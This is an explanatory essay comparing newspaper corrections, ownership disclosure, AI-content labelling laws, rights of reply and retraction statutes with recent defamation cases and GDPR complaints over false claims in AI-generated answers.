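| The false claim | Police arrested the mayor of Eastmere for fraud | Lets users recognise what they read |
| The right fact, with evidence | Police arrested a contractor with the same surname; police statement, 9:35 a.m. | Lets outsiders check the correction |
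| Period | First false answer 9:12 a.m., last 11:50 a.m. | Tells users which conversations to doubt |
| Product and settings | Model version, web search on, English, all regions | Lets engineers reproduce the fault |
| Cause | Old copy of the article in the retrieval index | Shows whether other answers have the same fault |
| Repair | Deleted the copy and two stored summaries | Shows what might fail again |
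| Test results | False in 31 of 50 answers before the repair, 0 of 300 after | Shows whether the repair worked |
| Reach | 500 conversations, 430 users notified | Shows how many people still don't know |

Most of this is easy if the company keeps records of which documents and which model version produced each answer. The cause is harder to establish when the false claim came from the model's weights. In that case an honest company would state in the entry that the cause is unknown and the repair is only a workaround.

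Finding the people who received the false answer is probably the hardest part. The company would have to search stored conversations for the claim in many wordings, most likely with another language model. Suppose 10,000 conversations mention the mayor and 500 of them contain the false arrest. A good detector might find 95% of those 500, which is 475, and wrongly flag 2% of the other 9,500, which is 190. Of the 665 people notified, 29% would never have seen the false claim and would learn of the accusation from the correction.

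A second check of the flagged conversations would reduce this number, and so would careful wording. The notice could appear directly under the false answer in the old conversation, where it would make sense to the person who had asked. It could say that police have not arrested the mayor and link to the evidence. Users who had no account or had deleted the conversation would have only the public log. Some people will also object to a company searching their conversations, even by machine. A company could let them opt out, but they would then miss corrections.

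A public log, like a public withdrawal notice, can repeat a false accusation against a private person. In such cases, the log could omit the person's name, and only affected users would receive the details. An entry about a wrong election date doesn't need this precaution and should be as easy to find as possible.

A company that kept a log like this would face the same incentive as the newspapers. Journalists would count the errors in its public log, while a competitor with no log would appear to make no mistakes. Outside testers such as Full Fact can reduce the competitor's advantage by testing every company's products with the same questions. They can't easily take over the job of correcting errors, because they don't know who received a false answer and because, in the experiment with the CBC, far fewer people changed their minds after an outsider raised doubts than after the publisher's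 own retraction.

Comparing companies by their number of entries would be misleading, as *The New York Times*'s nine corrections a day show. Maier's method would be better. Researchers could collect several thousand answers about recent local news, ask people with first-hand knowledge of the events to mark the errors, and report half of the errors through the company's ordinary feedback button. After a month, they could ask each question again many times and compare the reported errors with the unreported ones. If both groups improved equally, reporting an error through the button would have no more effect than complaining did at the ten newspapers.

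## The Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912 and labels on AI-written news

Corrections fix errors of fact, but an accurate article can still deceive readers who don't know who owns the newspaper or who paid for the text. In 1912 the US Congress required publishers to disclose both. The European Union now takes a similar approach to some AI-written news, and New York may follow.

### Hidden owners and paid articles

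Henry Barnhart, an Indiana congressman and longtime owner of a small-town newspaper, wrote the law's section on ownership. In an interview that Feightner reports in *Newspaper Criticized by Author of Publicity Law*, Barnhart said it had become almost a "common scandal" among newspaper people that outside interests were secretly financing publications. He mentioned the liquor trade and the head of the harvester trust, the dominant maker of farm machinery.

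Secrecy also harmed newspapers with nothing to hide. Barnhart said that people who wanted to hurt an honest editor would spread a story that some unpopular interest owned his paper, and before long half the community would at least half believe it. Without a public record of ownership, the editor had no easy way to disprove the story.

Paid articles misled readers in a similar way. A column praising a railway is less credible if the railway paid for it, but readers could not know about the payment when the column looked like the news around it.

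The Newspaper Publicity Act, as people came to call this section of the Post Office Appropriation Act of 1912, gave publishers three duties.

| Duty | What the publisher had to do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Twice a year, swear a statement naming the editors, managers and owners, and any shareholder or lender with at least 1%, then print it in the newspaper | Loss of mail privileges, ten days after a written warning |
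| Circulation | For daily newspapers, add the average number of copies that went to paying readers over the past six months | The same |
| Paid matter | Mark any article it took payment for with the word "advertisement" | A fine of $50 to $500 |

Religious, fraternal, temperance and scientific publications did not have to report their owners or circulation.

### Cheap postage as a lever

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of the press, so a direct order to newspapers would have been legally risky. But newspapers relied on the post, which Congress controlled. They travelled as second-class mail, at rates so low that letters cost eighty times as much to send, according to government figures that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Lewis Publishing Company v. Morgan* (1913). Second-class mail lost $70 million a year, as much as letters made in profit. Since 1879, a newspaper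 had qualified for these rates only if it had a known office, regular issues and a genuine list of subscribers, and did not exist mainly to carry advertising.

Two New York newspaper publishers sued. Lawyers for one, the Lewis Publishing Company, argued that the law's real purpose was "to regulate journalism". They said the Post Office had protested against the law and could carry a newspaper without telling the public who owned it. They also read the penalty as a complete ban from the mail.

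The Court unanimously upheld the law but read the penalty more narrowly, so that a publisher who refused to comply would lose only the second-class rates and could still mail newspapers at ordinary prices. The disclosures were therefore conditions of a subsidy that publishers could turn down, although probably few daily newspapers could have afforded to. The ruling did not settle whether Congress could demand the same disclosures from a publisher that took no subsidy. Michael Gibson, quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lewis Publishing Company v. Morgan*, thought the press as a whole had benefited from the defeat because the Court had approved its cheap postage.

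### The concealed owner of the Indianapolis News

In 1919 it came out that Charles Warren Fairbanks, a former US vice-president who had died the year before, had secretly controlled the *Indianapolis News*. Barnhart told Feightner that the publisher had committed perjury if he had left Fairbanks out of the sworn statements, and that in that case the newspaper should lose its mail privileges.

Barnhart wanted someone to notify the Post Office of the violation. But by his own account, postal officials had told him about the hidden ownership some time after the law passed. He took it no further because enforcing the law was not his job. The officials apparently didn't either, since Feightner mentions no action against the newspaper.

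Feightner tells only one side of the story, quoting nobody from the *News* and leaving out the contents of its sworn statements. Barnhart was a Democrat and Fairbanks a Republican, and Barnhart plainly disliked the newspaper's politics.

Even so, a false statement could have gone undetected. The Post Office could tell which publishers had not filed and send them the letter that started the ten days. But to detect a false statement, someone would have had to examine the company's share register and perhaps work out whom a listed shareholder was really acting for. Officials may also have hesitated to impose such a heavy penalty on a large newspaper. Barnhart had originally proposed a fine, but the Senate replaced it with suspension from the mail, which local postmasters could impose only on orders from the department.

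### Europe's rule for AI-written text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a "deployer" that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose if AI generated or altered it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes, so the newspaper has this duty, not the company that made its language model.

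A publisher can leave out the label if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

In July, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpreted these terms, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. Under the guidelines, matters of public interest include politics, health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. A text is "published" only if it is open to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers, so a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see does not count.

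The labelling duty therefore leaves out most answers from AI assistants. Article 50 still requires their makers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks in the system's output. Platforms that only distribute other people's text don't have to label it. Template programs like the AP's earnings software probably fall outside the Act, because it is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

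The Commission requires reviewers to know the subject and deliberately examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking its facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on its substance and uses that authority. A spelling check, a quick approval, a check by another AI system or the mere existence of an editorial policy does not qualify. If AI software changes the substance after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

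In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help organisations comply. As Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing review procedures and professional standards, which in some countries include a press council's code. Other signatories must adopt a policy for review before publication and ensure that someone holds editorial responsibility. They must describe their procedures and staffing, but need not record each review. Any required label must show the letters "AI" where readers will notice them without clicking, such as beside the headline.

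National authorities handle most enforcement, and any member of the public can complain to them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* warns that organisations that don't sign the code may face more requests for information. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower amount is the limit, so a site with a turnover of €500,000 can be fined at most €15,000.

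### Two versions of a council report

Suppose the *Eastmere Courier*, an Irish newspaper, has a language model write 300 words from the minutes of a council meeting. The council has voted to close the swimming pool, which will save €240,000 over four years, but the model writes that closing it will save €240,000 a year.

In one version, the editor who covers the council checks every name and number in the article against the minutes, corrects the reported saving and approves the text. The *Courier*'s website names the company that publishes it and gives an address for complaints. The article needs no label, even though a machine wrote nearly all of it.

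If a busy editor instead changes only a comma and publishes the article without opening the minutes, the article needs a label at the top. It would still need one if a second model checked the first model's work, or if the publisher promised on its website that editors review everything. The carefully checked version would also need a label if software later rewrote its opening to attract readers from search engines and nobody checked the result.

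If the model had got the saving right, both editors might have published identical articles. The authority could not then have told from the text which article needed a label, just as the Post Office could not tell whether a statement of ownership was false by reading it.

### New York's labelling bill

The New York legislature passed the Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act (FAIR News Act) in June 2026 with support from both parties, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (2026). The original bill, shown on the New York State Senate's page for *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025), covered labelling, human oversight of AI systems and protection for journalists' jobs, but the version that passed kept only the labelling requirement. The Act would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had "substantially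 composed, authored, or otherwise created".

R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided on the bill as of 1 October. She has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and it would take effect 60 days after she signed. The attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, and could ask a court to stop publication.

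Hochul's other decisions don't clearly indicate whether she will sign the FAIR News Act. On 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate output, partly because it also covered artistic work and might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act covers only news, so it avoids the objection about art, but it affects speech that American courts protect strongly. Hochul could also sign it in return for changes next year. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, counted at least five such deals among the 61 bills she had just finished deciding.

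New York's exemption differs from Europe's. In New York, a news organisation could leave out the label if the content was eligible for copyright, which in the United States depends on how much of the creative work a person did. The same article could therefore need a label in one place but not the other.

| How the article came about | EU rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes it and nobody checks it | Label | Label |
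| AI writes it, and an editor checks every fact but changes nothing | No label | Probably a label |
| AI drafts it, and a reporter rewrites most of it without checking the facts | Label | Probably no label |
| A radio station passes on an agency's AI-written report | The duty does not fall on the station | The station may be liable |

The last row reflects a complaint by the New York State Broadcasters Association that a station could break the law without knowing that an outside supplier had used AI. Europe avoids that unfairness, but listeners may never get a label if the agency leaves it out.

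Europe's test is better for readers who want to know whether somebody checked the facts. An editor can confirm every number in an AI-written report of a council meeting without adding any creative work. It is also possible for a reporter to rewrite the whole report elegantly and still repeat an incorrect savings figure.

Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press has a broader objection to the New York bill. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), he says that disclosures about business, such as who owns a station, differ from disclosures about editorial work. He argues that by singling out one technology, the state would force news organisations to take a position in a public controversy. The 1912 law was easier to defend on this point because it covered who owned a newspaper and who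 had paid for an article, not how reporters wrote. It also came with a subsidy. New York already offers local news $30 million a year in payroll tax credits, and lawmakers could try making labels a condition of receiving them. Courts might not accept that today, and publishers that did not receive the credits could ignore the condition.

### How much newspaper text AI writes

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used an AI detector called Pangram to examine 186,507 articles published on the websites of 1,528 newspapers from June to September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, classifying about 5% of the full sample as AI-generated and 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The flagged share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Weather stories had the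 highest rate of any subject.

The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They also report that 94% of the publishers did not disclose it, but this figure is based on the newspapers' policies rather than on labels in the articles. It combines the 186 newspapers that had no public policy on AI with the two that banned it. The other twelve had a public policy that allowed AI.

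False alarms are unlikely to explain the main result, though detectors do make mistakes and some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release, or 0.1%. At that rate, false alarms would account for about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles. The rate might be higher for local news than for opinion pieces from national newspapers. In a separate test, a rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same result for 98% of the articles Pangram labeled "human" but only 78% of those it labeled "AI".

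The detector also cannot show how a newsroom used AI, which is a larger problem for anyone judging a labelling law. A "mixed" article might be a reporter's own work with a few sentences polished by a chatbot, or it might contain an AI-written statement from somebody else. The researchers cite a *Calexico Chronicle* article that Pangram classed as human, although it included a quotation that AI had probably written before the reporter received it. A detector also cannot show whether an editor checked the facts, which is what matters under Article 50(4).

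The researchers reviewed 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human. They found at least one invented claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the others. If the reviewers knew which group an article belonged to, they may have looked harder at the AI articles. Even so, the gap is so large that many of the AI articles probably never had the kind of review the Commission describes.

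### What a label does to trust

The same figures suggest how much a label could tell a reader. Suppose that 5% of articles are AI-generated and 41% of these contain an invented claim, compared with 5% of the rest. Leaving out the mixed articles, the chance that a randomly chosen article contains one is

$$0.05 \times 41\% + 0.95 \times 5\% \approx 7\%$$

Labelling every AI-generated article would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that an article is unreliable from 7% to 41% for labelled articles and lower it to 5% for the others. The label is useful only while the labelled articles are less reliable. If newsrooms checked them properly, the label would make readers distrust sound reporting.

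Experiments suggest that readers would distrust news labeled as AI-written. Russell and colleagues cite 2022 work by Longoni and others, which found that people judge identical content differently when they learn that AI wrote it. Two 2025 studies, by Toff and Simon and by Lee and others, found that disclosing machine authorship made news less credible. Readers rarely notice AI writing without disclosure, so a publisher that says nothing usually avoids this loss of credibility.

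A label may not protect readers from a misleading argument. Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labels often failed to make AI-written messages less persuasive. A reader may therefore think less of a labelled article and still believe it. But the experiments measured different things, and credibility ratings for a news report may not predict how people respond to a political argument.

Readers still say they want labels. In Pew Research Center surveys, which Russell and colleagues also cite, 76% of Americans said it was highly important to know whether AI had written what they were reading, and 56% said they would have less confidence in an article if it had. Corrections draw a similar response, since the public wants publishers to admit errors but thinks less of those that do.

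### Whether the exemption rewards real editing

Publishers have a good argument for an exemption like Europe's. An editor who has checked an article is equally responsible for it whether a reporter, an agency or a machine wrote the first draft. The broadcasters object that the New York bill could make a station liable even if its story was accurate. R Street adds that editors who can't tell which articles the law covers will label everything to be safe. If every article had a label, readers couldn't use the labels to tell which ones to doubt. Labeling everything would also burden small newspapers the most, because Russell and colleagues found that they were the most likely to use AI.

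Supporters of regulation don't trust newsrooms to police themselves. Patricia Fahy, the New York bill's sponsor in the state senate, said in The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) that the bill would protect public trust in reporting. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that news organisations can change their AI guidelines at will and nobody can enforce them. The same criticism fairly applies to the European exemption, because media companies can meet its conditions through their existing procedures.

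On paper the exemption rewards real editing, because it demands a fact-check. In practice a publisher has three choices. It can label the article and lose some trust, pay an editor to check it, or skip both and claim that somebody checked it. Suppose that a site with a turnover of €500,000 publishes 1,000 AI-written articles a year, that a proper check takes 20 minutes and that an editor costs €30 an hour. Checking everything costs €10,000 a year, and the maximum fine is €15,000. If the site risks one such fine a year, pretending is cheaper unless the chance of getting it exceeds

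$$\frac{10{,}000}{15{,}000} \approx 67\%$$

No authority is likely to catch two in three such sites. This calculation leaves out libel claims and reputational damage, and a large publisher has far more to fear from a fine of 3% of its turnover. But it suggests that small sites have little reason to fear the law, and the American audit found the most AI text at small newspapers. Most AI-written news in Europe will probably appear without a label, with editing that ranges from careful to none.

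The machine-readable marks that AI companies must now add could help an authority find AI-written articles, but they can't prove that nobody reviewed the text. A simple log would be better evidence. For each article, the publishing system could record who opened the source documents, when that person approved the text and what they changed. If an authority received a complaint about an article with an obvious error, it could ask for the log. If one editor had approved 52 articles in a day, as many as appeared under a single name at Quartz, the claim of careful review would be hard to believe.

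Publishers would have reason to resist. The New York broadcasters already object that the attorney general could examine every newsroom to see whether a story needed a label. A log might also lead officials to a confidential source. An independent auditor could inspect the logs instead and tell the authority only whether the reviews took place.

Researchers can test the exemption from outside the newsroom by repeating the American audit in Europe. They could fact-check a few hundred flagged articles without labels, along with articles written by people. If editors were really reviewing the AI text, the two groups should have similar error rates. A gap like the one between 41% and 5% would mean that many publishers were claiming an exemption they did not qualify for.

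## The French right of reply, retraction statutes and libel by AI

Labels warn readers but don't help a person whom a story falsely accuses. French law entitles that person to publish a reply in the same newspaper. In the United States, the editor decides whether to print a reply, but many states lower the damages a newspaper may have to pay if it corrects the story promptly. Courts in Europe and the United States are now deciding what people can demand when an AI answer contains false claims about them.

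### Space in the newspaper as a legal right

France created the right of reply in a press law of 25 March 1822. Anyone a newspaper named or otherwise identified could send a reply up to twice as long as the article. The owner or publisher had to print it free within three days, or in the next issue if none came out before then. Refusal carried a fine of 50 to 500 francs.

The press law of 29 July 1881, which is still in force, kept the right in Article 13 and added a rule about prominence. Parliament later shortened the replies. The main rules for newspapers today are:

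| Question | Article 13 |
|---|---|
| Who may reply? | Anyone the newspaper names or makes identifiable |
| How long may the reply be? | As long as the article, though always up to 50 lines and never more than 200 |
| Where does it go? | In the same place and the same type as the article, with nothing inserted into it |
| By when? | Within three days for a daily newspaper, or 24 hours during an election campaign |
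| What if the newspaper refuses? | A fine of up to €3,750, and a court can order it to print the reply |

The person doesn't have to prove that the article was false, or that the reply is true. In answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 17556*, the justice minister described the right as open to anyone named or identified. French courts let editors refuse a reply only on narrow grounds, for example if it has nothing to do with the article, breaks the law or attacks a third party. Because nobody has to decide who is right, the reply can appear while readers still remember the story. But a newspaper may have to print a lie in answer to an accurate report.

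Editors sometimes refuse anyway. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n°1916 du 3 novembre 2020* (2020) concerns a woman who sent two replies, through bailiffs, to a daily newspaper on the island of Réunion. The newspaper did not print one and printed the other without meeting the requirements of Article 13. She took the case to the criminal courts, and France's highest court partly overturned the lower court's ruling. Enforcing the right to an answer within three days can therefore take years.

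The right also covers websites. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 738* traces the online version to Article 13 and notes that associations as well as individuals can exercise the right of reply.

### Why American newspapers can refuse

Florida had a similar law from 1913, though only for election candidates. If a newspaper attacked a candidate's character or record, the candidate could demand free space for a reply as prominent as the attack. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* criticised Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader who was running for the state legislature, and refused to print his replies, so he sued under the law.

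In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down Florida's right-of-reply law. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought that any enforceable right to space would mean the government telling editors what to print, which the First Amendment forbids. He still took the case for such laws seriously, since a few companies owned most newspapers, starting a new one was very expensive, and many citizens had no practical way to answer the press.

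Burger wrote that the law in effect penalised a newspaper for what it had published, because a reply took up paper, typesetting time and space that the editor might have wanted for something else. Editors might avoid the penalty by saying less about candidates, and voters would then learn less. He added that even if a reply cost nothing, the law would intrude on the work of editors, who use their judgement to decide what goes into a newspaper and how to treat public issues. The Court had treated broadcasters differently five years earlier, when it upheld the Fairness Doctrine.

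Florida's law did not require the candidate to show that the newspaper had made a mistake. Justice William Brennan wrote separately that the ruling did not decide whether a state could order a retraction after someone had proved a story false and defamatory.

### California's price for silence

Most American states took a less intrusive course. Their retraction statutes let a newspaper refuse to correct a story, but it then risks paying more if it loses a libel case. One example is section 48a of California's Civil Code.

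Suppose Eastmere is in California, and the mayor reads a false report in the *Courier* that police have arrested him. He has 20 days to write to the newspaper, identify the false statement and demand a correction. The newspaper then has three weeks to publish one about as conspicuously as the original story. If it does, he can recover only *special damages*, the financial losses he can prove, such as a cancelled consulting contract. If it doesn't, he can also seek *general damages* for injury to his reputation and feelings, and in the worst cases punitive damages. Either way, he still has to win the libel case, and as a public official he must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

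In the experiment with the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, a retraction somewhat reduced trust in the publisher and mainly benefited its readers. A retraction statute changes the publisher's incentive to stay silent by giving it something in return for retracting.

The statute does not protect every publisher. In 1976 the *National Enquirer* falsely reported that the comedian Carol Burnett had behaved boisterously in a Washington restaurant, and later retracted the story. A California appeals court ruled in 1983 that the tabloid, which prepared its stories well in advance, was not a newspaper under the statute. The court offered Burnett a choice between $200,000 in damages and a new trial. California has since extended the statute to online publications that carry news at least once a week. An AI assistant produces news much faster than the *Enquirer* did, but a judge might doubt that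 private answers to individual users count as a "publication".

The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a 1993 model law that only a few states have adopted, would fit AI companies better. It covers all kinds of publishers and requires a correction to be reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience as the false statement. For an AI assistant, that audience is the people who received the false answer.

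### Newspapers that reprint a false agency story

Someone who repeats a libel is normally as liable as the person who first made it. That rule would make wire copy risky to print, so American courts developed an exception. In *Layne v. Tribune Company* (1933), the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a newspaper was not liable for reprinting a false agency dispatch unless it had been negligent. The court reasoned that no newspaper could verify every item from an established agency and still publish on time.

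The defence covers a newspaper that takes a story from a reputable agency, does not change it substantially, doesn't know that it is false and has no reason to doubt it. It does not protect the agency that wrote the story. A subscriber that printed the AP's report about General Electric's tax refund would have had a good defence for the first 35 minutes. The withdrawal notice then gave the newspaper a reason to doubt the story, so leaving it online would have been much harder to defend.

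### ChatGPT's invented embezzler

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented a case in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI without first asking it for a correction.

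A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) gives three independent grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice. He had no damages to recover. Tedone, writing a year later, mentions no appeal.

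The court also applied a retraction rule to OpenAI. ABA Journal reports that Walters could not get punitive damages because he had not requested a correction or retraction. So OpenAI never had to show how it would have handled such a request.

The ruling is a weak guide to harder cases. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about mistakes and knew that ChatGPT's information ended before the lawsuit began. Goldman, a law professor who has no sympathy for Walters's claim, notes that if such warnings were enough on their own, there would be nothing left to litigate. He also points out that the court judged OpenAI's care by the practices of an industry whose standards OpenAI largely sets.

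### Wolf River's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has evidence of harm, which Walters lacked. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint, none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. In March 2025 a customer gave up a $150,000 contract because of what Google had shown, even though the chief executive had explained that it was false.

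Wolf River sued that month. Google later said, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that it acted quickly to fix the problem as soon as it found out. Google's statement is hard to judge because it is unclear whether Wolf River complained before suing.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the latest known ruling, in which a judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. Wolf River had told Google that it lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later put its damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested these figures. Wolf River probably isn't a public figure, so it would have to prove only negligence.

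### Robby Starbuck's letters to Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His complaint said he had alerted the company the previous year and that the false answers had continued. Starbuck and Meta settled in August without a ruling on whether Meta was liable, and he then advised the company on AI bias.

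His case against Google has gone further. Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out what he alleges, without deciding whether it is true:

- In December 2023 he complained on the social network X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day.
- In February 2024 he complained again. The employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.
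- Google's legal department received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025.
- Between 14 August and 17 October 2025, Google's AI produced 22 false statements, including that he had sexually assaulted a minor, abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist and shot a man in the leg.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who read the statements or that Google had acted with actual malice. It did not argue that any of the statements were true. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026, so Starbuck can now demand documents and testimony from Google. She found *Walters* of little help because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, and because Starbuck said he had warned Google beforehand. She also noted that a refusal to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice.

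The decision is only a limited defeat for Google, because at this stage in Delaware a claim only has to be possible. The judge had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they covered. Some of the evidence is also weak. Starbuck says 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, but the figure comes from Google's AI, which he says generates false information about him. The judge accepted that the figure might be right and left the question for later.

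### Summaries that go further than their sources

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes American suits over a subtler kind of error, brought by Sergii Grybniak against Google and X. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who writes the blog, counts them as the eighth and ninth AI libel suits in US courts. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found only that he had failed to register the sale, and he later settled without admitting fraud. The AI answers said a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. He says the answers continued after he told both companies.

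Such mistakes are common in libel suits against newspapers. They will probably be harder for AI companies to prevent than invented lawsuits, because most of the answer is true and the cited sources are real. A program that checked whether the sources mentioned Grybniak and fraud would approve the answer.

Volokh argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that notice should matter greatly. If someone tells a company that its software regularly makes a specific false claim, and the company doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it, the company could be liable even under the strict test for public figures. No American court has yet reached a final judgment on that basis.

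### German injunctions

German courts have moved faster. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary order against xAI after its assistant, Grok, falsely said that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The Munich Regional Court issued a fuller ruling in 2026, in a case that two publishers brought against Google.

People who searched for the publishers, Verlagshaus24 and GeraMond, along with the word "scam" got an AI Overview saying the company was "known for dubious business practices". According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, Google's autocomplete suggested the word, and the AI had confused the publishers with other companies. The publishers sent Google a formal legal warning. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on 10 February 2026, after the warning, still produced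 a similar answer.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument because the overview had combined material from several sources into an answer of its own, which readers could understand without opening a link. It ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the costs. Google planned to appeal, according to Connor at Deutsche Welle. The order is temporary, as UTS (2026) notes, and does not bind other courts.

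This remedy suits AI better than damages do in one respect, because the publishers did not have to wait for a full trial to get an order to stop the false answers. American judges seldom grant such an order in a libel case before trial, because it would restrict speech that may turn out to be lawful.

### The right to rectification

Individuals in the European Union can also use Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles them to have a company correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. If the data are incomplete, they can add a supplementary statement, which resembles a short right of reply. The company normally has a month to respond. It must also tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Only individuals have this right, so the Munich publishers could not have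 used it.

OpenAI has cited technical difficulty as a reason for not correcting ChatGPT's false statements about people. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority told the company to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI offered erasure and said it could not yet make corrections. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained in 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI said it could not block the wrong date without blocking everything else about him. In 2025 noyb filed another complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons, in an answer that also included accurate details about his family and home town.

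The plea is partly fair, because engineers can't edit a single date in a model's weights. But the person affected needs correct answers, which retrieval or a filter can often provide. The difficulty justifies allowing different methods of repair, but not leaving the answer wrong.

Regulators also disagree about what the right covers. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can demand corrections only to its inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board concluded that year that some models do contain personal data, depending on how easily someone could extract it. On either view, the right can apply to a model's output, which is what matters to a person with a false murder charge in a chatbot's answers.

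### A reply attached to AI answers

An AI company could let people file a reply, which it would show under any answer that names them. Applying Article 13 literally would be unworkable. The fifty lines it allows hold roughly 350 words in newsprint, so a short answer that named five councillors could come with 1,750 words of replies. A limit of 50 words and a link would be more sensible.

Deciding when to show the reply is harder. If every answer about the mayor of Eastmere included his statement that he was never arrested, it would spread the rumour to people who had asked about the town budget. The company could instead show the statement only when an answer mentions the arrest, but software that recognised the false accusation reliably enough to attach a reply could also block the accusation.

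A reply is therefore most useful when the facts are in dispute and the company should not decide who is right. Grybniak could state that he settled without admitting fraud, and readers could weigh this against the regulator's accusation. The company would have to verify his identity and keep his statement out of answers about other people with the same name. It would also have to prevent the model from treating his reply as established fact in later answers, because he, like anyone using Article 13, would not have to prove it.

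In the United States, a law requiring this would probably fail under *Tornillo*. The court's argument about cost would be weaker here, because a link takes up almost no space. Its argument about editorial judgement would depend on whether courts regard AI answers as the company's own speech. A company that claimed the answers as its own speech would have a good defence against compulsory replies, but would find it harder to deny responsibility for libellous answers. Companies can offer replies voluntarily in either case.

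### Lower damages for a prompt repair

A retraction statute for AI would first have to define a repair. A newspaper publishes a correction once, but an AI company must stop a claim that may reappear in new words. A reasonable test would be about 300 answers in a row without the claim, as in the correction log, but to varied questions, along with a notice to the users the company can identify. Three weeks is also too long for software. A few days would usually be enough to update a retrieval index or a filter, and the company could have more time to find related errors.

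Starbuck's case shows why those related errors matter. Seventeen of the 22 statements fall within three weeks of his second letter, so California's deadline would have excused a slow response to most of them. But the statements contain many different accusations, and a letter about the Capitol riot could not have warned Google about an invented shooting two months later. If each new falsehood required a new letter and started a new deadline, he might have to keep writing letters indefinitely, even if Google met every deadline. A better rule would let him report a pattern, and would protect the company only if it then tested a broad range of questions about him.

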